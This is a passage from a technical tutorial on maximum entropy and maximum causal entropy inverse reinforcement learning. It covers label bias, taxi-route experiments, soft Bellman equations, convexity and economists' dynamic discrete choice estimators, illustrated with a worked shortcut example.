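Loops in the road network also cause difficulty, because they allow infinitely many paths. Suppose two streets leave a junction and return to it, each with a reward of −0.5. Every extra circuit multiplies the total weight by $2e^{-0.5}\approx1.21$, so $Z$ is infinite even though every street has a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that this cannot happen at the best-fitting reward weights if the demonstrations all end, but a learner may pass through weights where it does happen before reaching the best fit. In practice, the learner limits the length of the paths.

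### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues use a map like this one to compare their model with a softmax expert with hard Q-values. If all three routes are equally good, their model gives each a probability of one third. In the softmax model, the driver first chooses between the bridge and the shared road. Both have the same hard Q-value, so each gets a probability of one half. The north and south routes split the shared road's half, so each gets one quarter.

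The north and south routes get less probability because they pass through an extra choice. This is label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences of text. It has some odd consequences:

- The best route may not be the most likely one. If the north route is better than the other two by 0.4, the action-level model gives it 36% and the bridge 40%. The path model gives it 43% and the others 29% each.
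- Direction matters. On the way home, all three routes start from the same junction, so the action-level model gives each a third.
- The inferred reward changes. If the driver takes the bridge on 20% of trips, the action-level model needs $w=-1.39$, twice the path model's estimate.

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes a method that clusters demonstrations and learns several reward functions. It cites label bias as the reason for using the path model.

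The bias comes from the hard Q-values, so a model can avoid it and still choose one action at a time. The action probabilities from the backward pass are also a softmax, but over soft Q-values, $r(s,a)+V(s')$. Gleave and Toyer prove that when transitions are deterministic, these choices reproduce the path distribution exactly. Multiplying the probabilities along a path cancels each intermediate $V$ and leaves the exponential of the path's reward divided by $Z$ at the start. With three equally good routes, the road shared by two of them has a hard Q-value of 0 but a soft Q-value of $\ln2$, which makes up for the later split.

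The bias is a defect if the driver compares complete routes before setting out. Such a driver has no reason to avoid routes with more junctions, so the action-level model would give a wrong estimate of their preferences. But a driver who thinks only about the best way onward at each junction might well split trips 50/25/25, as that model predicts.

The path model has its own weakness because its probabilities depend on what counts as a separate path. If the north and south routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would probably think of them as one route, but the path model still assigns them a combined two thirds of the trips.

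Closing the south route would help distinguish the two kinds of driver. With the weights fitted above, the path model predicts that the bridge's share will rise from 20% to 33%, while the action-level model predicts no change.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They matched the recordings to a road map and split them at long stops into about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

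Each of the 300,000 road segments was a state, and the actions were the possible moves at intersections. The 22 features were miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and counts of turns such as left, right and hard left. Trips had different destinations but shared one set of weights. The researchers compared each demonstrated path only with a smaller set of reasonably good paths, to save time and limit circular routes.

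"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared its path-level model with the fastest route, with maximum margin planning, and with the action-level softmax model. It used the action-level model both to find the most likely path and to supply costs for an ordinary route planner. Every method predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

| Method | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
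|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the action-level model by only about one percentage point of distance, so label bias did little harm to the predicted routes. The gap in log probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, a typical test route was about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum entropy model as under the action-level model. Part of that gap may come from the smaller set of paths, since excluding bad routes leaves more probability for good ones.

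The path probabilities can also be used to predict where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, a destination becomes less likely when the driver's route so far would be an inefficient way to reach it. For example, a taxi heading west is probably not going somewhere in the east.

In later work, the researchers added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion to the model. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* reports that it then matched 82.6% of the distance overall, and at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. Models that predicted the next turn directly from the driver's destination and recent roads matched about 62% of the distance.

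Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the two passes of the original 2008 algorithm only approximate the visit frequencies in general, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their own algorithm computes the frequencies exactly, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the longest demonstration. Fitting a model to 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, on a network of 292,604 road segments, took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation.

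Snoswell and colleagues report that, on 5,808 test trips, the exact version matched a median of 64.3% of the distance, against 50.5% for the shortest route. The 2008 algorithm matched 31.4%, barely better than the 27.1% for random weights. These results are hard to reconcile with those from Pittsburgh. The cities and features differed, and the smaller set of paths in Pittsburgh may have kept the worst errors out of the original study.

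### Adding random transitions

If actions have random outcomes, a path depends on luck as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues imagine drawing the outcome of every possible action in advance. Once the outcomes are drawn, the environment is deterministic and the path formula applies. The full distribution is an average over all possible draws, and there are generally too many to compute it.

They therefore assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and that the partition function is the same for every draw. This gives

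$$P(\tau|w)\approx\frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the probability of its random outcomes. Snoswell and colleagues later derived the same formula without these assumptions. They look for the distribution that matches the expert's features and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the product of the transition probabilities alone. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another.

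Neither derivation requires an action's outcomes to keep their true probabilities once the rewards are included, so the model can assign probabilities to paths as if the driver had some control over which outcome occurs.

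## Why does a random environment call for causal entropy?

The shortcut example shows how far the 2008 approximation can go wrong. A trip can follow three paths: the safe road, a shortcut that reaches the goal, and a shortcut that ends in the ditch. Multiplying the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of its outcomes gives weights of $e^g$, $\tfrac12e^g$ and $\tfrac12e^b$. The expert reaches the goal nine times for every trip that ends in the ditch, so

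$$\frac{\tfrac32e^g}{\tfrac12e^b}=9,\qquad\text{and}\qquad g-b=\ln3\approx1.10.$$

The three paths then have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They match the expert's feature expectations of (0.9, 0.1), but only because the shortcut succeeds 75% of the time in the model instead of the real 50%. In the model, the driver also takes the shortcut on 40% of trips instead of 20%. A learner that took the shortcut that often on the real roads would end up in the ditch on 20% of trips, twice as often as the expert.

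Making the ditch worse hardly helps, because the probability of the safe road never exceeds 2/3. As $b$ falls, the weight of the ditch path approaches zero, but the safe road still has weight $e^g$ and the successful shortcut $\tfrac12e^g$. With $g=1$ and $b=-100$, the approximation predicts that the driver will take the shortcut on one trip in three and succeed every time. Gleave and Toyer note that discounting can even make the shortcut more likely than the safe road, because the shortcut reaches the goal a step earlier. With $g=1$, if the shortcut's reward is undiscounted and the safe road's arrives one step later, the shortcut is more likely when $\gamma$ is below about 0.31.

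Rare prizes have a more extreme effect. Suppose a lottery ticket wins with probability one in a million, the prize is worth 20, and losing or not buying is worth zero. The winning path has a weight of $e^{20}/10^6\approx485$, and the other two paths each have a weight of about 1, so the approximation predicts that 99.6% of people will win.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, trace the problem to how such a model values a random action. It scores the shortcut at $\log(\tfrac12e^g+\tfrac12e^b)$ instead of the average, $(g+b)/2$. In effect, the driver can choose the good outcome by accepting a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. Here the penalty is $\ln2\approx0.69$ however bad the ditch is, so the odds in favour of the safe road never exceed two to one.

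### The randomness that the driver controls

One might try to fix this by keeping the true odds and maximising the entropy of the whole path. Gleave and Toyer show why that fails too. For a fixed starting state and no discounting, the entropy of a path splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{path})=\underbrace{\sum_t H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)}_{\text{transition entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_t H(A_t\mid S_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

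The first part measures uncertainty about where actions lead, and the second measures uncertainty about which actions the agent chooses. Maximising their sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes, whether or not the agent prefers them.

If the driver takes the safe road with probability $x$, the transition entropy is $(1-x)\ln2$, since only the shortcut has a random outcome. With no information about the driver's preferences, the sum of causal and transition entropy is highest at $x=1/3$, when all three paths are equally likely. The driver would then take the shortcut on two trips in three only because its outcome is random. Causal entropy alone is highest at $x=1/2$, when the driver is equally likely to choose either road.

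With the true odds, only one policy matches (0.9, 0.1), so both objectives give the 80/20 split. They still imply different rewards, because counting transition entropy gives the shortcut an extra $\ln2$ that the reward has to offset to produce the same split.

| Method | Predicted share of the safe road | Inferred $g-b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 approximation | 60% | 1.10 |
| Entropy of the whole path, with the true odds | 80% | 4.16 |
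| Causal entropy | 80% | 2.77 |

A different candidate is the entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. In the shortcut example it is always zero, because anyone who sees whether the car passed through the middle state knows which road the driver took. This measure would treat a driver who flips a coin as perfectly predictable. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has happened before it:

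$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\sum_t H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

Causal entropy comes from information theory, where engineers use it to analyse communication channels with feedback. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (2013), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey describe the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In the shortcut example, the driver is the unknown process and the roads are the known one.

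### From the constraint to the soft Bellman equations

Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations. For a task with $T$ steps, in which the policy may depend on the time $t$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mu(\pi)=\mu_E,$$

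where the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. Discounting the entropy as well keeps it in proportion to the discounted rewards. Giving the feature constraint a vector of multipliers $w$ produces the Lagrangian

$$\Lambda(\pi,w)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]-w\cdot\mu_E.$$

For fixed $w$, the last term is constant. The rest is an ordinary planning problem with reward $w\cdot\phi$ and a bonus of $-\log\pi$, which is larger for less likely actions.

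We can solve it backwards from the final step. Suppose that in some state each action $a$ has a value $Q(a)$, including everything that follows. The best probabilities maximise $\sum_a\pi(a)\,[Q(a)-\log\pi(a)]$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier that keeps the total at 1, makes $Q(a)-\log\pi(a)$ the same for every action. If we call this common value $V$, then $\pi(a)=e^{Q(a)-V}$, and because the probabilities add up to 1, $V=\log\sum_ae^{Q(a)}$. The average of a constant is the constant itself, so $V$ is also the value of the state, which we can use one step earlier. Repeating this gives the soft Bellman equations:

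$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a)&=w\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}_{t+1}(s'),\\ V^{\text{soft}}_t(s)&=\log\sum_ae^{Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a)},\\ \pi_t(a|s)&=e^{Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a)-V^{\text{soft}}_t(s)}.\end{aligned}$$

$Q^{\text{soft}}$ is the soft Q-value, and applying the equations repeatedly is called soft value iteration. Because soft value iteration resembles ordinary planning, Gleave and Toyer consider it somewhat justified to read the multipliers as reward weights.

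In the shortcut example, the driver makes only one decision, so the soft Q-values equal the hard ones and the 80/20 split again gives $g-b=2\ln4\approx2.77$.

The causal version changes one line of code in the 2008 backward pass, averaging $\log Z$ instead of $Z$ over an action's outcomes. The two versions agree when each action has only one outcome. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues published a recursion for random transitions that they described as exact, but as printed it has the average of $Z$ in the exponent. This disagrees with their own formula for deterministic transitions, so the $Z$ is probably a misprint for $\log Z$.

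### The algorithm

Substituting the best policy for each $w$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the weights alone, called the dual function:

$$D(w)=V^{\text{soft}}_0(s_0)-w\cdot\mu_E,\qquad\nabla D(w)=\mu(\pi_w)-\mu_E.$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $\pi_w$ is the softmax policy for the weights $w$. The gradient is again the gap between the two sets of feature expectations. The learner minimises $D$ as follows:

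1. Set the weights $w$ to zero.
2. Compute the reward $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ for every state and action.
3. Set $V^{\text{soft}}_T(s)=0$ for every state.
4. For $t=T-1$ down to 0, compute $Q^{\text{soft}}_t$, $V^{\text{soft}}_t$ and $\pi_t$ from the soft Bellman equations.
5. Put a probability of 1 on the starting state, $d_0(s_0)=1$.
6. For each $t$ from 0 to $T-2$, move this probability forwards with $d_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)$.
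7. Add up the model's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi_w)=\sum_{t,s,a}\gamma^t\,d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,\phi(s,a)$.
8. Update the weights with $w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(\mu_E-\mu(\pi_w))$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
9. Return to step 2 unless the two sets of feature expectations are close enough.

Steps 4 and 6 take most of the time. Each needs on the order of $T|A||S|^2$ operations if any state can follow any other. With 1,000 states, four actions and 100 time steps, the two passes together take about 800 million operations per update. If each action has at most three possible outcomes, they take about 2.4 million.

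For the ten trips, the weights start at zero, which gives an even split between the roads and feature expectations of (0.75, 0.25). The update direction is therefore (0.15, −0.15), which raises $g$ and lowers $b$. With a step size of 1, the learner gets within 1% of the solution, $g=1.39$ and $b=-1.39$, after about 50 rounds. The two rewards are equal and opposite only because the search started at zero, since adding the same amount to both would leave the driver's choices unchanged.

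### Is the problem convex?

Minimising $D$ solves the original problem only if the two problems have the same optimal value, a property called strong duality. Convex problems usually have it, but Gleave and Toyer point out that this one is not convex in the action probabilities. Suppose the driver can reach a village only by turning left at two successive junctions, and the expert reaches it on a quarter of trips. Left-turn probabilities of (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) both match the expert, but their midpoint, (0.625, 0.625), leads to the village on 39% of trips, so it does not match.

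The difficulty disappears with different variables. In terms of the occupancy measure $\rho$, feature expectations are linear, and so are the flow conditions that Syed and colleagues used in their linear program. The causal entropy becomes

$$-\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')},$$

which is concave. The restated problem is therefore convex, and the learner recovers a policy from $\rho$ by the same division as in that program. For tasks with a time limit, $\rho$ needs a separate entry for each time step. Ziebart and colleagues call the original problem convex, which may look like a contradiction, but their variables are the probabilities of whole action sequences given the states, and the constraints are linear in those.

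Strong duality also requires that some policy match the expert's features, and the simplest proof requires a matching policy that gives every action a positive probability. Raw averages from a few trips can be impossible for any policy to match. A single observed trip that ended in the ditch would give averages of (0, 1), but no driver can end up there more than half the time. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by computing the expert's and the model's expectations from the same transition probabilities, which amounts to counting the driver's choices instead of their outcomes.

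A driver who always takes the safe road fails the second condition, which we can again handle by accepting an approximate match. If each feature may be off by up to 0.05, the maximum entropy policy takes the safe road on 90% of trips, which gives $g-b=2\ln9\approx4.39$. The tolerance then sets the size of the reward, much as the bound on rewards does in a margin method.

### Likelihood and worst-case predictions

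As in the 2008 method, the same weights maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Each choice has a log-probability of $Q^{\text{soft}}-V^{\text{soft}}$, and the soft Q-value contains the expected $V^{\text{soft}}$ of the next state. When we add up the choices along a complete trip, each state's value cancels against the expectation from the step before. On average this leaves

$$w\cdot\mu_E-V^{\text{soft}}_0(s_0)=-D(w),$$

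so maximising the likelihood and minimising the dual are the same problem. $V^{\text{soft}}$ is convex in the weights, so the log-likelihood is concave. When $\gamma<1$, the equivalence holds for a discounted likelihood, which multiplies the log-probability of the choice at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

The cancellation assumes that outcomes in the recordings occur as often as their probabilities imply, which matters a lot with ten trips. If both shortcuts had ended in the ditch, the raw feature averages would be (0.8, 0.2), and matching them would give $g-b\approx0.81$. If both had reached the goal, no finite value of $g-b$ would match the averages. Maximizing the likelihood of the choices gives $g-b\approx2.77$ in both cases, because the driver chose the same roads.

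Ziebart and colleagues also extend the maximum entropy method's worst-case guarantee to a forecaster who predicts one action at a time, knowing only what has happened so far. The adversary may choose any policy that matches the known features, and the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the worst-case expected log-loss.

This follows from the soft Bellman equations. By the cancellation above, the expected loss of $\pi_w$ is $V^{\text{soft}}_0(s_0)-w\cdot\mu_E$ whichever policy with the expert's features the adversary chooses. That loss equals the causal entropy of $\pi_w$. If the adversary plays $\pi_w$ itself, no forecaster can expect a smaller loss, so no forecaster has a smaller worst-case expected loss than $\pi_w$.

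The 2008 approximation has no such guarantee. Against the real driver, its 60/40 forecast has an expected loss of 0.59 per trip, compared with 0.50 for the causal model. The causal model's guarantee covers only predictions in the environment where the learner fitted the weights, and depends on knowing the transition probabilities. The guarantee does not establish that the driver has the inferred reward.

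### Soft and hard Q-values

Soft and hard Q-values differ once the driver has a second choice to make. Suppose that two equally good roads lead from the middle state to the goal. The hard value of the middle state is still $g$, but its soft value is $\log(e^g+e^g)=g+\ln2$. If the driver again takes the safe road on 80% of trips, the soft model requires

$$\frac{g-b}{2}+\ln2=\ln4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g-b=2\ln2\approx1.39.$$

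The hard model still gives 2.77. Under the soft model, the same choices imply that the driver minds the ditch half as much, because the extra road accounts for part of the preference for going that way. Removing this bonus altogether would bring back label bias.

The models also make different predictions:

| Change to the roads | Safe route, soft values | Safe route, hard values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
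| One of the two later roads closes | 67% | 80% |
| The shortcut becomes 90% reliable | 70% | 57% |

The two models' predictions differ here when a road is closed, as they did on the map with the bridge. The bonus makes sense for a driver who checks the traffic at the fork, because having two roads to choose from is then worth more than having one. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people have reasons for their choices, such as traffic, that the observer doesn't see. The bonus makes less sense for a driver who always takes the left fork out of habit.

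Soft values account for the driver's later mistakes, but adding an opportunity to make a mistake doesn't lower them. Suppose the second road from the middle state leads to the ditch, with $g-b=2.77$. The driver would take it on about 6% of visits and lose 0.16 in expected reward. The entropy bonus is 0.22, so the soft value of the middle state is about 0.06 higher than it would be without the bad road, though a cautious driver might well avoid such a junction. The average that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use in place of the log-sum-exp has no entropy bonus, so the bad road would lower the value by 0.16.

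These effects are large because the rewards are small. If every reward were 100 times larger, a bonus of $\ln2$ would hardly matter, the driver would almost always choose the best action, and soft values would approach hard ones.

### Tests with random outcomes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method in a helicopter simulator with random disturbances. They generated five 100-step demonstrations by adding noise to the actions of an ideal hovering controller. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The best controller for the costs learned by the causal entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. It is guaranteed to do no worse when costs are quadratic, as they were here.

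Another experiment compared causal entropy with a model that, like the 2008 method, averages over complete futures. Three agents chased or avoided each other on a 4×4 grid, where each attempt to move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. After training on five sequences of 40 steps, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' next moves better. The simulated agents chose optimal actions for randomly drawn planning horizons, so neither model described them exactly. Inferring all three agents' goals together also made the problem non-convex again, so the learner may not have found the best solution.

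The third experiment shows that the agent doesn't need to see the full state. A simulated mechanic tests and replaces parts of a car that won't start, and learns each test result only after choosing the test. The causal model bases each choice on the results so far. It predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. Here too the mechanic wasn't a perfect softmax expert, because the researchers added Gaussian noise to the hard value of each action.

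### Tasks without a fixed end

Many tasks, such as controlling traffic, have no natural last step. A distribution over infinitely long paths is generally not well defined, but a policy still is. With $\gamma<1$, each sweep of soft value iteration shrinks the error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the values converge to a single solution that does not depend on time. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma=0.99$.

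Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the discounted problem and a version that maximises the long-run average entropy can both be restated as convex problems. They applied their algorithms to a queueing problem inspired by air traffic management.

Infinite-horizon methods usually model a task that ends by keeping the agent in a final state forever, with its own reward. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations instead stop recording when the task ends, which implicitly sets that reward to zero. If the learned reward is positive everywhere else, the agent will try to prolong the task whatever else it has learned. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant reward for every step before a fall is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend comparing algorithms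 on tasks of fixed length.

*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024) extends the discounted method to large populations in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others. In one simulation, the agents are computers that decide whether to repair themselves as malware damages them. The expert's rule is deterministic, but the recovered policy is random near the point where the expert switches from waiting to repairing. The recovered policy chooses repair 13% of the time at the seventh of ten damage levels and 82% of the time at the eighth.

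A drawback of discounting in endless tasks is that it gives more weight to whatever the expert does first. With $\gamma=0.9$, behaviour after 22 steps counts for less than a tenth as much as behaviour at the start. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) matches long-run averages instead. For linear rewards, the problem remains convex in the occupancy measure. But without a discount factor, the errors in soft value iteration need not shrink, and values are determined only up to a constant.

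Their solution for more flexible rewards assumes that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to a next state drawn from one common distribution. If that chance is at least 10%, subtracting the common 10% leaves transition probabilities that add up to 0.9, so the errors shrink as they would with a discount factor of 0.9. The assumption fails for the shortcut because a driver in the ditch stays there and a driver at the goal never leaves.

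## How do economists estimate the same softmax model?

Economists call this model dynamic discrete choice, and were fitting it more than two decades before Ziebart and colleagues published the causal entropy method. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used it to study how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine. Rust had ten years of monthly mileage readings and repair records, and wanted to infer the costs Zurcher had in mind, including the goodwill the company would lose if a bus broke down. He described this as the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which starts from the costs and derives the best replacement rule.

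Replacing an engine cost about 25% more in the newest buses than in an older group, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust presumed that running costs rose faster with mileage in the newer buses. But the mileage at replacement also varied a lot within each group. If Zurcher had followed a strictly optimal rule based on mileage alone, he would have replaced every engine in a group at the same mileage.

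### Optimal choices with hidden reasons

Dynamic discrete choice explains this variation by assuming that, before each decision, the agent sees a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ for every action that the observer cannot see. Each shock adds to that action's reward. For example, a driver might see that the shortcut is clear today. The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. This choice is optimal, but it looks random to anyone who cannot see the shocks.

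The standard model assumes that the shocks are new at every step, unrelated to earlier ones, and follow a Gumbel or extreme-value distribution with mean zero and scale $\sigma$. This distribution makes the mathematics easy. The probability that action $a$ is worth at most $x$ is

$$P\big(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)\le x\big)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))/\sigma-c}\big),$$

where $c\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The best action is worth at most $x$ only if every action is, so we multiply these probabilities. The product has the same form, with $Q(s,a)$ replaced by

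$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

The value of the best action therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, and its mean is $V(s)$. The probability of choosing an action is the derivative of $V(s)$ with respect to that action's Q-value, which gives the softmax formula with $1/\sigma$ in place of the confidence parameter $\alpha$.

The agent doesn't yet know the next step's shocks, so it values the next state at $V$, which averages over them. With $\sigma=1$, this gives the soft Bellman equations of maximum causal entropy IRL.

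In this model, the entropy of the agent's choice, multiplied by $\sigma$, is the average shock to the action it chooses. Rawat and Rust note that the shock to action $a$ averages $-\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$ when the agent chooses it. For the driver in the shortcut example, with $\sigma=1$, that is 1.61 on days when the driver takes the shortcut and 0.22 on other days. The overall average is 0.50, the entropy of an 80/20 split.

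*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) proves that for a broad class of shock distributions, choosing an action after seeing the shocks is equivalent to choosing action probabilities and receiving a bonus that depends on those probabilities. Gumbel shocks make the bonus equal to entropy, and other distributions give other bonuses.

### When the reason for the randomness matters

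Economists read the entropy bonus as the average of rewards that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust say that in IRL, by contrast, entropy acts as a direct preference for randomising, which they doubt people have. But Ziebart and colleagues' derivation does not need such a preference, because it uses entropy only to choose among policies that match the data. Rawat and Rust also mention an economic model in which entropy measures the cost of learning about the options, though that model covers only a single decision.

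These explanations imply the same probabilities, so observed choices in one environment cannot separate them. But they can differ on what would be good for the driver. With $\sigma=1$ and $g-b=2.77$, the safe road is better by 1.39 on an average day. The table shows how the driver's average welfare per trip would change if the shortcut were closed, or if an app picked the road at random with the driver's usual 80/20 odds.

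| Why the driver sometimes takes the shortcut | Shortcut closes | App picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that the observer cannot see | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| A taste for variety | −0.22 | 0 |
| Mistakes | +0.28 | 0 |

Closing the shortcut helps a driver who takes it by mistake but harms one who takes it on days when it is the better road. The app matches the driver's behaviour perfectly in both cases, but if the driver had good reasons, the app takes the shortcut on the wrong days. Without data on those reasons, the app would do better to take the safe road every time.

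The explanations can also lead to different predictions. If a driver's hidden reasons come from traffic reports and the reports stop, that driver will take the safe road on every trip, while a driver who likes variety will keep varying the route. Both would respond the same way to a repaired shortcut, provided the shocks stay the same.

Hidden reasons may also last. Roadworks could make the shortcut attractive for a whole month, so the driver would take it more often throughout that month. Such lasting reasons violate the assumption that each shock is unrelated to earlier ones. Rawat and Rust call that assumption restrictive and say that economists make it largely to keep the computation manageable.

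### Three ways to fit the model

All three classical estimators need the transition probabilities, which economists usually estimate first. They differ in how they find the Q-values.

Rust's **nested fixed point** algorithm is essentially the maximum causal entropy algorithm. Its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations in full for every trial reward, and its outer loop adjusts the reward until the likelihood stops rising. The result is the maximum likelihood estimate, which is statistically efficient, meaning that no other standard estimator is more precise in large samples.

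*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that nested fixed point and maximum causal entropy follow the same gradient when the reward is linear in the features and the two methods treat discounting the same way.

Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993). Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

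$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')}{\sigma},$$

so observed frequencies reveal differences in Q-values directly. For the driver's 80/20 split, with $\sigma=1$, the difference is again $\ln4\approx1.39$, and we can find it without any planning.

When later choices matter, the learner also has to work out how much of a Q-value comes from the future. The **conditional choice probability** estimator assumes that the agent will go on choosing with the observed frequencies:

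1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state from the data.
2. Compute the expected future features and the expected future entropy when the agent follows these probabilities.
3. Find the reward weights that make the observed choices most likely, holding the results of step 2 fixed.

If the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features, step 2 solves $K+1$ systems of linear equations once, and step 3 is then an ordinary logit regression. Oğuz and Bray point out that this method saves less computation for nonlinear rewards, because the learner generally has to re-evaluate the observed policy for every trial reward.

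Suppose the middle state on the safe road has a second exit into the ditch, and the driver took it on one of eight visits. Calculated from the observed frequencies, the middle state's value is $(7g+b)/8$ plus an entropy of 0.38. This makes the safe road better than the shortcut by $\tfrac38(g-b)+0.38$. Fitting both of the driver's choices gives $g-b\approx2.11$. The nested fixed point algorithm instead recalculates the middle state's value, $\log(e^g+e^b)$, for every trial reward, and gives 2.12. The standard error is about 1, so the difference between the two estimates is negligible.

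The estimates can differ more when the frequencies are unreliable, which can happen when some states have few or no observations. Errors in step 1 carry over to the reward, so Rawat and Rust describe the estimator as less efficient than nested fixed point.

*Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002) addresses this problem with the **nested pseudo-likelihood** estimator. This estimator begins like the previous one, then replaces the observed frequencies with the choice probabilities that the fitted reward implies and repeats steps 2 and 3. In the two-exit example, the first pass changes the estimated probability of the good exit from 87.5% to 89%, and the second pass gives $g-b\approx2.12$, the same as nested fixed point.

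One pass gets so close because the softmax policy already maximises the soft value. Near a maximum, a small error in the policy has almost no effect on the value. Aguirregabiria and Mira used this property to prove that errors in the first step do not reduce the precision of their estimator in large samples. Further passes can help in small samples. If they converge, they give the maximum likelihood estimate, but convergence is guaranteed only if the first policy estimate is close enough to the true policy.

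| Estimator | Planning required | Statistical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | A full solution for every trial reward | None |
| Conditional choice probabilities | No full solution; evaluates the observed policy once if the reward is linear | Errors in the observed frequencies affect the reward |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | No full solution; evaluates one policy per pass if the reward is linear, usually for fewer than ten passes | None in large samples |

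### Which estimator does best with little data?

Sanghvi and colleagues group these estimators with maximum causal entropy IRL. All of them maximise the likelihood of a softmax policy, but they differ in the policy they assume the agent will follow later. Nested fixed point and maximum causal entropy use the best policy for the current reward. The conditional choice probability method uses the observed policy, and nested pseudo-likelihood updates that policy between passes.

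With a linear reward, maximum causal entropy may work well even with few expert trajectories, because it only needs an estimate of the expert's average features. The other two methods need a reasonable estimate of the expert's action in every important state.

The researchers tested this idea in Obstacleworld, a grid with only three features, for paths, obstacles and the goal. Maximum causal entropy did well with a handful of trajectories, while the other two methods did poorly. With 50 trajectories, the gap had closed.

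The success of nested pseudo-likelihood also depended on which data were missing. When the researchers removed the policy estimates for a diagonal corridor, it still recovered the reward, because the expert's behaviour beside the corridor pointed towards the goal. It failed when they removed the estimates for everything below the corridor. Maximum causal entropy did well in both cases.

Maximum causal entropy had no such advantage in the other two environments. In a mountain-car problem with 10,000 states and a separate feature for each, all the methods did badly until they had about 400 trajectories, and then did equally well. They also performed alike in Objectworld, a grid of coloured objects, where a neural network represented the reward. In these cases the faster methods are the better choice:

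| Problem | Maximum causal entropy | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Conditional choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 10,000 states | 4,196 s | 589 s | 194 s |
| Objectworld, 32×32 grid, four colours | 472 s | 30 s | 11 s |
| Objectworld, 64×64 grid, four colours | 10,699 s | 341 s | 104 s |

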